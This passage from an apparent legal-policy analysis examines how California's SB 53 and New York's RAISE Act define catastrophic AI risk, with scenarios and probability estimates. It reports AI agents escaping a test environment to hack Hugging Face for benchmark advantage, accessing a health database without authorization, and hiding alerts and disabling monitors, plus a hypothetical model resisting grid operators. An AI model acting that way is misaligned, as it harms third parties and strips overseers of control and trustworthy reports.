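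The overnight attack should probably count as autonomous, because the criminal chose the target but didn't supervise the attack. If giving an initial instruction counted as supervision, the pathway would cover very little, since people start most agents by giving them a task. But a court could decide that choosing the target is a meaningful intervention.

SB 53 also doesn't specify whose oversight matters. A criminal's supervision of his own attack seems to count as human oversight, even though it makes the attack more dangerous. The definition could therefore cover an attack that a hacker left unsupervised but exclude an otherwise identical attack that he supervised.

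A cyberattack qualifies even if it matches none of the listed crimes. SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", so it is unclear whether reading files without permission is enough or whether the model has to damage or disrupt something. For other conduct, an assessor has to decide whether a human who did the same thing would be guilty of murder, assault, extortion or theft. This avoids arguments about whether a model can have a guilty mind, but the assessor still has to decide what mental state to attribute to the hypothetical human. Murder generally requires an intention to kill or an extreme disregard for life. If a model that runs a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and poisons 60 workers, a human operator who made the same mistake would usually be guilty of a lesser crime than murder, or of no crime.

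New York's repealed definition also covered crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. A plant operator who ignored repeated alarms might well be reckless, so a model that did the same could have met that definition. The current list leaves out most deaths caused by carelessness, even when the carelessness is severe.

### Why help counts for weapons but not for hacking

Suppose someone asks a model how to grow a pathogen, follows its advice and infects 80 people. That help is enough to meet the weapons pathway. The same person then asks the model to find a flaw in a bank's software, exploits the flaw himself and destroys $5 billion of records. On its face, the definition excludes this attack because a human carried it out and the cyber wording covers only what a model does unsupervised.

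There is a reasonable case for treating help with cyberattacks differently from help with weapons. Finding a software flaw to fix it is nearly the same task as finding one to exploit it, and security teams legitimately use models to find flaws. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for help releasing a nerve agent. A law that counted all cyber help might push developers to restrict tools that defenders need.

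The definition's other requirements weaken that argument. An assisted attack would count only if it met the casualty or dollar threshold in a single incident and the model contributed materially to it. Routine help with code would rarely meet all of these requirements. SB 53 also requires developers only to describe and manage the risk, which they can do without refusing to help security teams.

A better defence is that developers can also learn about assisted hacking from tests of autonomous hacking. A model that can break into a bank by itself can presumably help a person do so. But a model that fails halfway through an attack when it works alone might still let a skilled gang work ten times faster. A developer could therefore honestly report little risk of an autonomous billion-dollar attack even though its model made human attacks of that size much more likely.

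New York's old wording may have covered assisted hacking, because it included conduct amounting to soliciting or "aiding and abetting" a crime. But the model also had to act with "no meaningful human intervention", and it is unclear whether a hacker's requests would have counted as intervention. If they did, the clause would have covered only help that a model volunteered. If the condition instead referred to the model's own act of helping, the clause would have covered much of what hackers ask for, since nobody reviewed the answers before they went out. The second reading is more plausible, because aiding and abetting nearly always involves someone else who leads the crime. The developer could still have relied on the law's separate test for harm inflicted by another person.

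### Evading control

The evasion pathway covers a model that evades either its developer or its user. It requires neither a crime nor a lack of supervision, so a model that resists its operators while they are watching still qualifies if the incident is large enough.

The model itself must evade control. If thieves copy a model's weights and run it on their own servers, the developer has lost control, but the model hasn't evaded anyone. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, is similar because the user gets around the developer's safeguards and the model does what the user wants.

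The distinction is less clear when a criminal tells an agent to avoid the developer's monitoring and the agent works out how. The agent is then obeying its user while evading its developer. A human-led cyberattack could therefore fall within the definition even though the autonomous-conduct pathway does not cover it.

It is also unclear whether a model evades control when it pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means. This question arose after OpenAI's agents left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get data that would help them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had told the models to score as well as possible and had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber tasks, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute,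 a research organization, objected to calling the incident a "loss of human control". She argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function on a task the AI had been directed to do.

Khlaaf's point is a useful correction to stories about models with secret ambitions, but the statutory phrase doesn't depend on a model's ambitions. A developer controls a model partly by giving it a goal and partly by limiting what it can access. A model that breaks out of a sealed test environment has therefore most likely evaded control in the ordinary sense, even if it did so to finish its assignment.

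### What the exclusions compare

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The most important covers risk from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. An assessor therefore has to compare the model's output with books, journals, websites and other sources that don't depend on foundation models, not with other companies' chatbots.

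How much the exclusion covers depends on what makes two forms substantially similar. Output that repeats a page from a textbook is substantially similar to its source. But the steps for making a toxin might be scattered across a dozen papers, two of which contain errors. If a model collects the steps, corrects the errors and adapts the method to the user's equipment, it has produced something quite different from the papers, even if every fact in it was already public. Expert-level help usually involves this kind of work, so the exclusion probably removes less of the weapons pathway than it might seem to.

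One way to make the comparison is to give two groups of novices the same harmless practice task, with the model available to only one group. The other group should have no access to any foundation model, which is increasingly hard to arrange because search engines put AI-written answers above their results. A web page may also have started as a chatbot's output. If a user posts a model's instructions online, the developer could point to the page as a public source even though the information came from a foundation model, and the exclusion doesn't specify which of the two counts as the source.

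The exclusion also covers only information. When an agent breaks into a computer, its actions cause the harm, so the exclusion doesn't apply even if the technique was publicly available.

Another exclusion removes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the US military uses a model to plan a lawful strike that kills 60 people, the developer doesn't have to count it. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful federal acts, the acts of states, foreign governments or private companies, or harm caused by a criminal who steals a model from a government computer. It can be difficult for an assessor to apply in advance, because people often dispute the legality of an operation for years and the developer may know little about a classified one.

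The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution, though by the developer's activity rather than by the model.

To apply the material contribution test, an assessor has to compare the harm with what would probably have happened without the model. If a gang's existing malware destroys $2 billion of data and a model only translated the ransom note, the result would have been much the same without the model. If the model found the flaw that let the malware in, its contribution was material, even though the malware did the damage. The harm doesn't have to have been impossible without the model. A model that made an attack noticeably larger or more likely could meet the test, but SB 53 doesn't set a minimum for either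 increase.

Most AI agents combine a model with other software, such as a browser and a program that runs the model's commands. Khlaaf, commenting on the Hugging Face attack, drew attention to the tools that developers give their models. A developer could try to blame the tools, but the argument would be weak when the model selected which ones to use and where.

### Eight scenarios

Each hypothetical case in the table is a single incident that exceeds either the casualty or the dollar threshold. The verdicts are interpretations, since no court appears to have applied the definition.

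| Scenario | Catastrophic risk? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| A model coaches a novice through making a nerve agent, which puts 70 people in intensive care | Yes | "Expert-level assistance in the creation or release" |
| A model helps a man build a fertilizer bomb that kills 90 people | Almost certainly not | "Chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" |
| A gang directs each step of a ransomware attack in which a model writes the code, and $3 billion of data is lost | Probably not | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
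| An agent working alone wipes $3 billion of data from a cloud company's servers | Yes | "Cyberattack" |
| A model that runs a power grid misjudges demand, and 60 people die in the blackout | No | None of the pathways applies to an accident |
| The same model blocks the operators' attempts to take back the grid, and 60 people die | Yes | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| Accounts that a model runs unsupervised spread a false rumour, and 80 people die in the riot that follows | Probably not | Persuasion is not a listed crime |
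| The US military uses a model to plan a lawful strike that kills 60 people | No | "Lawful activity of the federal government" |

The two grid cases have the same number of deaths and perhaps the same faulty model. They differ in whether the operators tried to intervene and the model stopped them. A developer that wants to prevent blackouts would study both, but SB 53 requires it to assess only the one in which the model resists. The accident could also become a qualifying incident partway through, if the model first made an unintentional mistake and then resisted correction. It might then be hard to establish how many people died after the resistance began.

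The riot would be a closer case if the model had urged people to kill, because a human who did that might share responsibility for murder. New York's old definition expressly covered soliciting a crime. Both versions exclude persuasion that breaks no law. If a model talked thousands of people out of taking an effective medicine, the deaths would not fall under any of the listed pathways, and it would also be hard to tie them to a single incident.

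### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November, describes coordinated action by hundreds of agents. About 700 took part, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

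On those facts the attack fits the autonomous-conduct pathway, because it was a cyberattack and people who don't know about an attack can hardly be supervising it. Unless a court adopts something like Khlaaf's view, the attack also fits the evasion pathway, because the agents left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. The autonomous-conduct pathway is enough on its own, so the dispute about whether the models went "rogue" matters less than it seems.

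There are no reports of deaths or injuries from the attack, and no published estimate puts the property loss near $1 billion. That rules out every kind of reportable incident except deception of the developer.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a workshop paper by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), points out that a clause like the one on deception determines whether an event that hasn't yet caused harm is reportable. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count, but ExploitGym was a test of hacking, so that exception probably wouldn't help OpenAI. It's less clear whether the agents deceived anyone, because breaking through a security barrier defeats a control but doesn't necessarily fool the people who built it.

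Some of the state's later allegations are closer to the statutory wording. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models concealed misbehavior and tried to deceive monitors, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that hides an alert to keep its actions from being noticed has arguably used a deceptive technique. Whether OpenAI had to report such an episode would then depend on how much the episode increased the risk of a disaster on the statutory scale, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to measure that increase.

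### The Australian health data

The other incident came a month earlier. According to the International Business Times UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four non-profits against five AI companies, describes an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, apparently in the same incident.

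The definition doesn't require the victims to be in California. The agent seems to have acted without human direction, so the autonomous-conduct pathway applies if unauthorized access counts as a cyberattack. The evasion pathway might apply too, depending on what limits OpenAI had set.

This harm is even harder to fit into the definition than Hugging Face's. People may suffer badly when a stranger reads their medical records, but a loss of privacy is neither a serious injury nor, on most readings, a loss of property. An agent could read the health records of a whole country without meeting the casualty or dollar test, unless a court treated the records as lost property worth more than $1 billion. On the public facts, no critical safety incident report was due for this access either, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that met the separate rule.

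Other definitions of an AI incident would treat the two events differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" as well as harm, so both events could well qualify. The EU's AI Act mostly requires actual harm, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, but one death is enough, and so is a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Access to health records could conceivably meet the last condition. The EU definition also has no list of pathways, so the grid accident in the table could qualify without proof of a crime or an evasion of control.

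Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. The Hugging Face attack shows why that gap matters. It revealed a good deal about what autonomous agents could do to a company with more valuable systems, but SB 53's incident rules probably didn't require OpenAI to report it to the state.

### Reports and enforcement

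Neither OpenAI nor California appears to have published a report to the Office of Emergency Services about either incident, but OpenAI may still have sent one. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the office's anonymized, aggregated yearly summaries don't begin until January 2027. A company can also report voluntarily. New York's reporting duty has not yet started.

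The office may also have learned about the attacks from the confidential summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send it. An agent that can take over another company's servers is evidence about the chance of a much larger attack, so a competent assessment after July should have covered it. Those summaries are also exempt from the records law.

California has taken enforcement action over the attacks, mainly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the same two grounds. The state had already opened an investigation and served a subpoena. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) dates the subpoena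 to September, while the International Business Times UK dates it to October.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. A nuisance claim doesn't require a minimum number of casualties or dollars in damage. According to the International Business Times UK, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe tests to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the benefit to society, so the state can rely on danger that hasn't yet caused a disaster. The state is also asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for civil penalties.

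Those penalties could be larger, however. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, but the total could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled.

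The state could perhaps still use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair ones. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published frontier AI framework, ignoring them could violate SB 53 even though nobody was hurt, because the duty to comply with the framework doesn't depend on an incident.

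OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state complains that OpenAI has withheld details of the full set of incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state as calling what the company handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information".

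Private groups have also sued before any harm reached the statutory thresholds. A public interest law non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The four non-profits' later complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and includes much smaller events, such as a model's false report to the Philadelphia police.

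Senator Wiener and the New York Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the two laws, joined the Illinois representative Daniel Didech in September 2026 in calling on AI companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They described the pact as an addition to government action, which they expected to be slower than the technology. OpenAI proposed amending SB 53 to include stronger protections against models circumventing a developer's internal security controls, in addition to the monitoring rule it had suggested for attacks on third parties, Engadget reported. Such protections would cover a model's escape from a test environment even if it had not yet attacked anyone.

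## Turning the definition into a probability estimate

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer describe a catastrophic risk in words alone. This fits current AI risk management, which puts little emphasis on numbers, as Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. But the definition is specific enough to support a probability estimate.

An exceedance probability fits the definition best. It is the chance that at least one incident in a stated period exceeds a given size. Here, that means the yearly chance that the developer's model materially contributes, through a listed pathway, to at least one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

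The simplest estimate multiplies the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the share of successes whose harm exceeds the threshold. The product, usually written λ, is the average number of qualifying incidents a year. If incidents happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). When λ is small, this chance is nearly equal to λ, so an average of 0.02 incidents a year means a chance of about 2 percent. When λ is 2, the chance is about 86 percent.

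A developer can add the averages for different pathways before converting them to a probability, as long as it doesn't double-count incidents that exceed both the casualty and the dollar threshold. It also has to state the period the estimate covers, because a risk of 1 percent a year comes to almost 10 percent over a decade.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know how likely its new model is to contribute to a chemical attack with more than 50 casualties. The inputs below are invented. Before the release, ten groups a year attempt such an attack. After it, twelve do, and eight of them use the model. Six of those eight would have tried anyway, and the other two try only because the model is available.

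| Group of attackers | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Share of successes with more than 50 casualties | Qualifying attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if the developer never releases the model | 10 | 2% | 20% | 0.040 |
| Those who don't use the model after its release | 4 | 2% | 20% | 0.016 |
| Those who use the model after its release | 8 | 4% | 25% | 0.080 |

The total risk after the release is 0.096 attacks a year, or a 9.2 percent chance of at least one. Without the model, the chance would have been 3.9 percent, so the model adds a little over 5 percentage points.

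Neither the total nor the added risk quite matches the definition, because the total includes attackers who never used the model and the added risk leaves out attacks that the model helped with but that would have happened anyway. If doubling an attacker's chance of success is a material contribution, all 0.08 attacks in the bottom row count, and the statutory figure is 7.7 percent. An assessor who counted only attacks that could not have happened without the model would subtract the 0.024 attacks a year that six of the eight groups would have managed unaided and report 5.4 percent.

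The choice of baseline matters even more when a rival already offers a similar model. The rival's model doesn't reduce the statutory figure much, because the eight groups would still be using this developer's model, and the exclusion for public information compares a model's output only with sources other than foundation models. A developer could still argue that its release adds almost no risk, since attackers would otherwise use the rival's model, and that may be sensible to consider before a release.

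The inputs are also hard to know. If all three are wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer could be as low as 0.3 percent or as high as 88 percent. Errors often partly cancel, so a fairer method is Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing each input at random from its plausible range many times and reporting the spread of results. If the three errors are independent, and a factor of three either way covers 90 percent of the possibilities for each input, then 90 percent of the results fall between about 1 and 41 percent.

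The formula also treats attacks as unrelated, but Aum Shinrikyo used sarin in Matsumoto and then in Tokyo nine months later. When one group attacks repeatedly, attacks cluster, so the chance of at least one in a given year is somewhat lower than the formula gives for the same average number of attacks.

### Exceedance probability and expected harm

Like the casualty count itself, an exceedance probability doesn't show how far an incident exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer finds a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 100,000. The attack is ten times as likely to exceed the threshold, but the pandemic's expected harm (deaths multiplied by probability) is about 167 times as large, at 100 deaths a year compared with 0.6.

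Expected harm has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on the largest outcomes, which people usually know least about. It also treats a 0.1 percent annual chance of 100,000 deaths as equal to a certain 100 deaths a year, though most governments would treat the two very differently.

A developer can avoid choosing between them by estimating the chance of exceeding several sizes, such as 50, 1,000 and 100,000 casualties. Engineers plot such estimates on an F-N diagram, which shows how often accidents kill at least N people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that regulators who limit the risk of deaths more often set a likelihood for each of several sizes than for just one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each give only one size and no likelihood.

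### What past terrorist attacks suggest

Records of terrorism give some idea of how the frequency of attacks falls as the number of victims rises. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied 10,878 attacks between 1968 and 2006 that killed or injured at least one person. Above a certain size, the attacks followed a power law, meaning that the frequency of attacks with x victims was proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant estimated from the data. The frequency of attacks with *at least* x victims is then proportional to x^(−(α−1)).

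Halving the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, as California did, multiplies the frequency of qualifying attacks by 2^(α−1), regardless of the total number of attacks a year.

| Attacks in the data | Estimated α | Frequency above 50 divided by frequency above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All weapons, deaths only | 2.38 | 2.6 |
| All weapons, deaths and injuries | 2.48 | 2.8 |
| Industrialized countries, deaths and injuries | 2.02 | 2.0 |
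| Chemical or biological weapons, deaths and injuries | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The change would have made qualifying terrorist attacks almost three times as frequent overall, but qualifying chemical and biological attacks, which are closest to the weapons pathway, only about 40 percent more frequent. A lower α means very large attacks are relatively common, so a smaller share of the attacks above 50 casualties falls between 50 and 100.

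The chemical and biological estimate rests on only 19 attacks. Its standard error of 0.2 alone allows an increase of anything from about 23 to 62 percent. Clauset and colleagues warn that the casualty figure for the largest attack, the Tokyo sarin attack, is too high. All the injury figures include minor injuries, so they don't match the statutory count of deaths and serious injuries. For attacks with all weapons, the power law for total casualties begins at 47, so the statutory threshold is barely inside the range where it applies.

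The same 19 attacks give a rough baseline for a world without capable AI. They happened about once every two years, and with α at 1.5, about 14 percent would have had more than 50 casualties. This implies a 6.7 percent yearly chance of at least one such attack somewhere in the world, or between 3 and 14 percent if α is one standard error higher or lower. Since most of the casualties may have been minor injuries, the chance of exceeding the statutory threshold was probably smaller.

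Expected harm is much harder to estimate from these data. When α is 2 or less, a power law has no finite average, because ever larger attacks contribute too much to the sum. An analyst has to choose a maximum attack size, and the estimate depends on that choice. With α at 1.5, raising the maximum from 10,000 casualties to 100 million raises the average from 100 casualties per attack to 10,000. The chance of exceeding 50 casualties hardly changes, which is a good reason to estimate exceedance even if expected harm is the better guide to priorities.

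Extrapolating to very large attacks is risky for a related reason: the data on past attacks cannot show which type of curve is right. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely it had been that at least one attack from 1968 to 2007 would kill at least as many people as the 11 September 2001 attack on New York (2,749), given the other deadly attacks in that period. They drew thousands of random samples from the record, fitted a curve to each, and calculated the probability from it. To allow for the uncertainty about the curve, they repeated this with three types.

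The estimates ranged from 11 to 35 percent over the 40 years. The 35 percent estimate had a 90 percent confidence interval of 18 to 67 percent. A developer estimating the chance of a pandemic would be extrapolating much further, from fewer cases. The chance of reaching the 50-casualty threshold is easier to estimate because that number is closer to the size of past attacks.

Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) to comments on their paper argues that the frequency of much smaller attacks can support accurate estimates for large ones. That would help an AI developer, which is likely to see many small or failed attempts before a large one succeeds. But the forecasts assume that the process behind the attacks stays roughly the same, and Clauset and Woodard accept that technology will probably change it in the long run. A model that helps amateurs make nerve agents could raise the number of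 attempts, their success rate and the share that become very large.

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) reports that the pattern holds when attacks are grouped by weapon type or level of economic development, but not when they are grouped by region or tactic. One therefore can't simply scale a worldwide estimate down to North America or to suicide bombings.

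Most large attacks would not count under the AI laws. Clauset and Woodard use 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the 2007 level, as one scenario for the future. With their average power-law fit, roughly 17 of those attacks would kill more than 50 people. Nearly all would be carried out by people using guns, bombs or fire, and the pathways listed in the laws don't cover such attacks. Catastrophes as the laws define them are therefore rare much more because of the pathways than because of the casualty threshold of 50.

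### An estimate for cyberattacks

There is far more data on cybercrime than on chemical terrorism, but much of it doesn't measure what a probability estimate needs. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated how much harm a very capable model would add and compared the result with SB 53's $1 billion threshold. They wanted a common minimum standard for AI companies, whose capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders can hardly compare them.

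Anterola and colleagues started from an existing estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

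They then divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to sabotage of a whole country's systems. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attempts a year (N) by the chance of success (P) and the average harm per success (h). To estimate AI's effect, they considered how many extra attempts there would be if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

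For example, they assumed that large companies face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year and that the model would increase that number by 10 percent. Mythos Preview completed every step of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 trials, so they gave each of the 5,000 extra attempts a 60 percent chance of success. At $4 million per success, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The added harm from all ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion.

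They adjusted this total for different ways of releasing the model. The range in the table reflects only the uncertainty about the $500 billion.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
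| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

On these figures, safeguards would have to cut the harm from public access by about 98.5 percent to bring it down to $1 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues stress that the adjustments for each kind of release are their own untested assumptions. They consider only the result for unrestricted public access to be robust.

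Even that result doesn't show that the model creates a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense. As they point out, their figures are yearly totals, while SB 53 requires more than $1 billion from a single incident. About 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, with average losses between $10,000 and $550,000.

The same inputs can be used to estimate an exceedance probability, here the chance of an incident that causes more than $1 billion in harm. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cause that much on average: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and national-scale sabotage, at $10 billion. The extra attempts in those two categories would succeed about 0.0026 times a year, so a model that adds $67.9 billion of harm a year could have only about a 0.26 percent yearly chance of adding a billion-dollar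 incident.

That figure is too low if harm varies much within each category. The extra attacks on software suppliers, for instance, succeed 0.35 times a year and cause an average loss of $500 million each. If one in ten of them exceeded $1 billion, they would add 0.035 qualifying incidents a year, about 13 times as many as the other two categories together. The averages don't show whether one in ten is realistic, so an estimate for the statutory threshold needs the spread of losses as well as their mean.

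The comparison with SB 53 has other problems. Anterola and colleagues model people who use AI to commit crimes, but the law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Many of the attacks behind the $67.9 billion would therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage each one did. The $500 billion baseline also includes spending on defence, which isn't damage to a victim's property.

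The calculation probably understates the harm in one respect, because it counts only extra attempts and assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If the gangs behind the original 50,000 ransomware attempts also raised their success rate from 50 to 60 percent, the model would add $32 billion in ransomware harm rather than $12 billion. On the other hand, the calculation does not subtract the harm that defenders could prevent by using AI. Anterola and colleagues tested the effect of this omission by removing all the harm from the simpler crimes, where they think AI defences work best, and $18.25 billion remained.

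They also had a second estimate of how often an attack on a large company succeeds. *Toward quantitative modeling of cybersecurity risks due to AI misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) had estimated the chance of completing each phase of a ransomware attack on a smaller business. This was the paper's only scenario with a human Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. Multiplying the probabilities for each phase gives a success rate of 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the 60 percent from the simulated network.

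Replacing 60 percent with 8.4 percent would only reduce the total to about $52 billion, because petty crime makes up much of it, but the sevenfold difference matters a great deal for a serious attack on one large company. The simulated network may be easier than a real one, and the experts were judging a different kind of attack.

Given these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed standard on a model's capability rather than the dollar total. They suggest that stronger safeguards should apply once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at least sometimes within a fixed computing budget, which an outside tester could check.

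### Why biological attacks are harder to estimate

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to estimate a probability. They divided an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining the material, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it, and avoiding detection. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the six stages.

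Because the stage probabilities are multiplied together, help with any one stage can raise the overall chance only so much. If attackers already get through planning half the time, a model that made planning perfect would at most double the overall chance. If they can prepare the material only one time in 20, perfect help with that stage could multiply the chance by 20. Most current tests cover planning and some laboratory knowledge. The field has no agreed test of how much AI helps with preparation or delivery, which are probably among the main obstacles.

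An attacker may be able to complete some stages by any of several routes. To obtain an organism, for example, they might order synthetic DNA, take a sample from a patient or find the organism in the environment. If each of these three routes had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 27 percent, so an assessor who considered only one route would understate the risk.

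The experiments so far don't settle the question. In 2024, researchers at RAND compared attack plans by teams with and without a chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, but the models were much weaker than today's. Anthropic has since run trials in which people write laboratory protocols. People helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the comparison group, and those helped by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less useful. The trials were small, and doubling the score doesn't mean an attack is twice as likely.

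Expert opinion is the main alternative, but Anterola and colleagues found no published exercise that asked biosecurity experts for the probability of every stage, started from a clear baseline and was accepted across companies. They cite a survey based on 130 expert interviews in which about 76 percent expressed concern about AI misuse in biology, but the survey can't supply any of the missing inputs because it measured concern rather than probability. And since sophisticated biological attacks have been very rare in modern times, nobody could check the experts' estimates against results.

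This pessimism applies more to pandemics than to the statutory threshold. The paper's scenarios involve mass casualties, some far worse than COVID-19. An attack that seriously injures 51 people needs much less skill, and there is at least a little history to learn from. The salmonella attack in Oregon hospitalized about 45 people without advanced biology. Anterola and colleagues recognize that a standard built around pandemics would miss many attacks that meet the statutory test, though they describe that test as more than 50 deaths. Because the test also counts serious injuries, such a standard would miss even more attacks than they suggest.

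### The British criterion

British safety regulation uses almost the same number of people as SB 53 but adds a frequency. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees major industrial hazards, set out the rule in paragraph 136 of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. As usually stated, the rule is that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

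HSE staff extended this point to accidents of other sizes when they assessed chemical sites. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, assumes that the acceptable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so the limit for an accident with 500 deaths would be 1 in 50,000 a year. The guidance converts the limits for all accident sizes into a single expected loss of life of 75,000, but doesn't state the unit. That figure matches the criterion almost exactly if it means deaths per million years and the largest possible accident kills about 1,000 people.

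A company may accept a risk in the wide middle region below the upper limit only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting every safety measure whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance sets the bottom of this region at about a hundredth of the upper limit. Below that, following established good practice is usually enough.

Both AI examples exceed HSE's limit, but the comparison isn't fair because the limit applies to a single industrial site. The invented chemical estimate of 7.7 percent a year is 385 times the limit, and the 0.26 percent from the cyber figures is 13 times the limit, although it concerns money, not deaths. Britain has many industrial sites, and if 1,000 of them were exactly at the limit, the country could expect an accident of this size every five years. One AI model may have hundreds of millions of users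 worldwide, so its limit could reasonably be higher than a single site's.

In the British system, HSE used numbers to decide how closely to examine a site, but it still relied on judgement for the final decision. The withdrawn guidance told inspectors to treat their estimates as indications of risk, not exact values. It said HSE's policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk purely because of the number of people it could kill at once, and it encouraged voluntary improvements at low or reasonable cost instead.

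### Should the laws include a probability?

Supporters of a numeric limit can point to older industries that have one. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For each plant, the British nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

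Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to do something similar for AI. A company that sets its limit in advance can't wait to see an estimate and then decide that the result is acceptable. The same limit can apply to chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which helps a company avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a larger risk from the other. A limit on risk also lets developers choose their safeguards, so it shouldn't go out of date as quickly as a list of required measures. They also argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much danger the public should accept. That argument is especially strong for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which let the company that profits from a model decide first whether a risk is "material".

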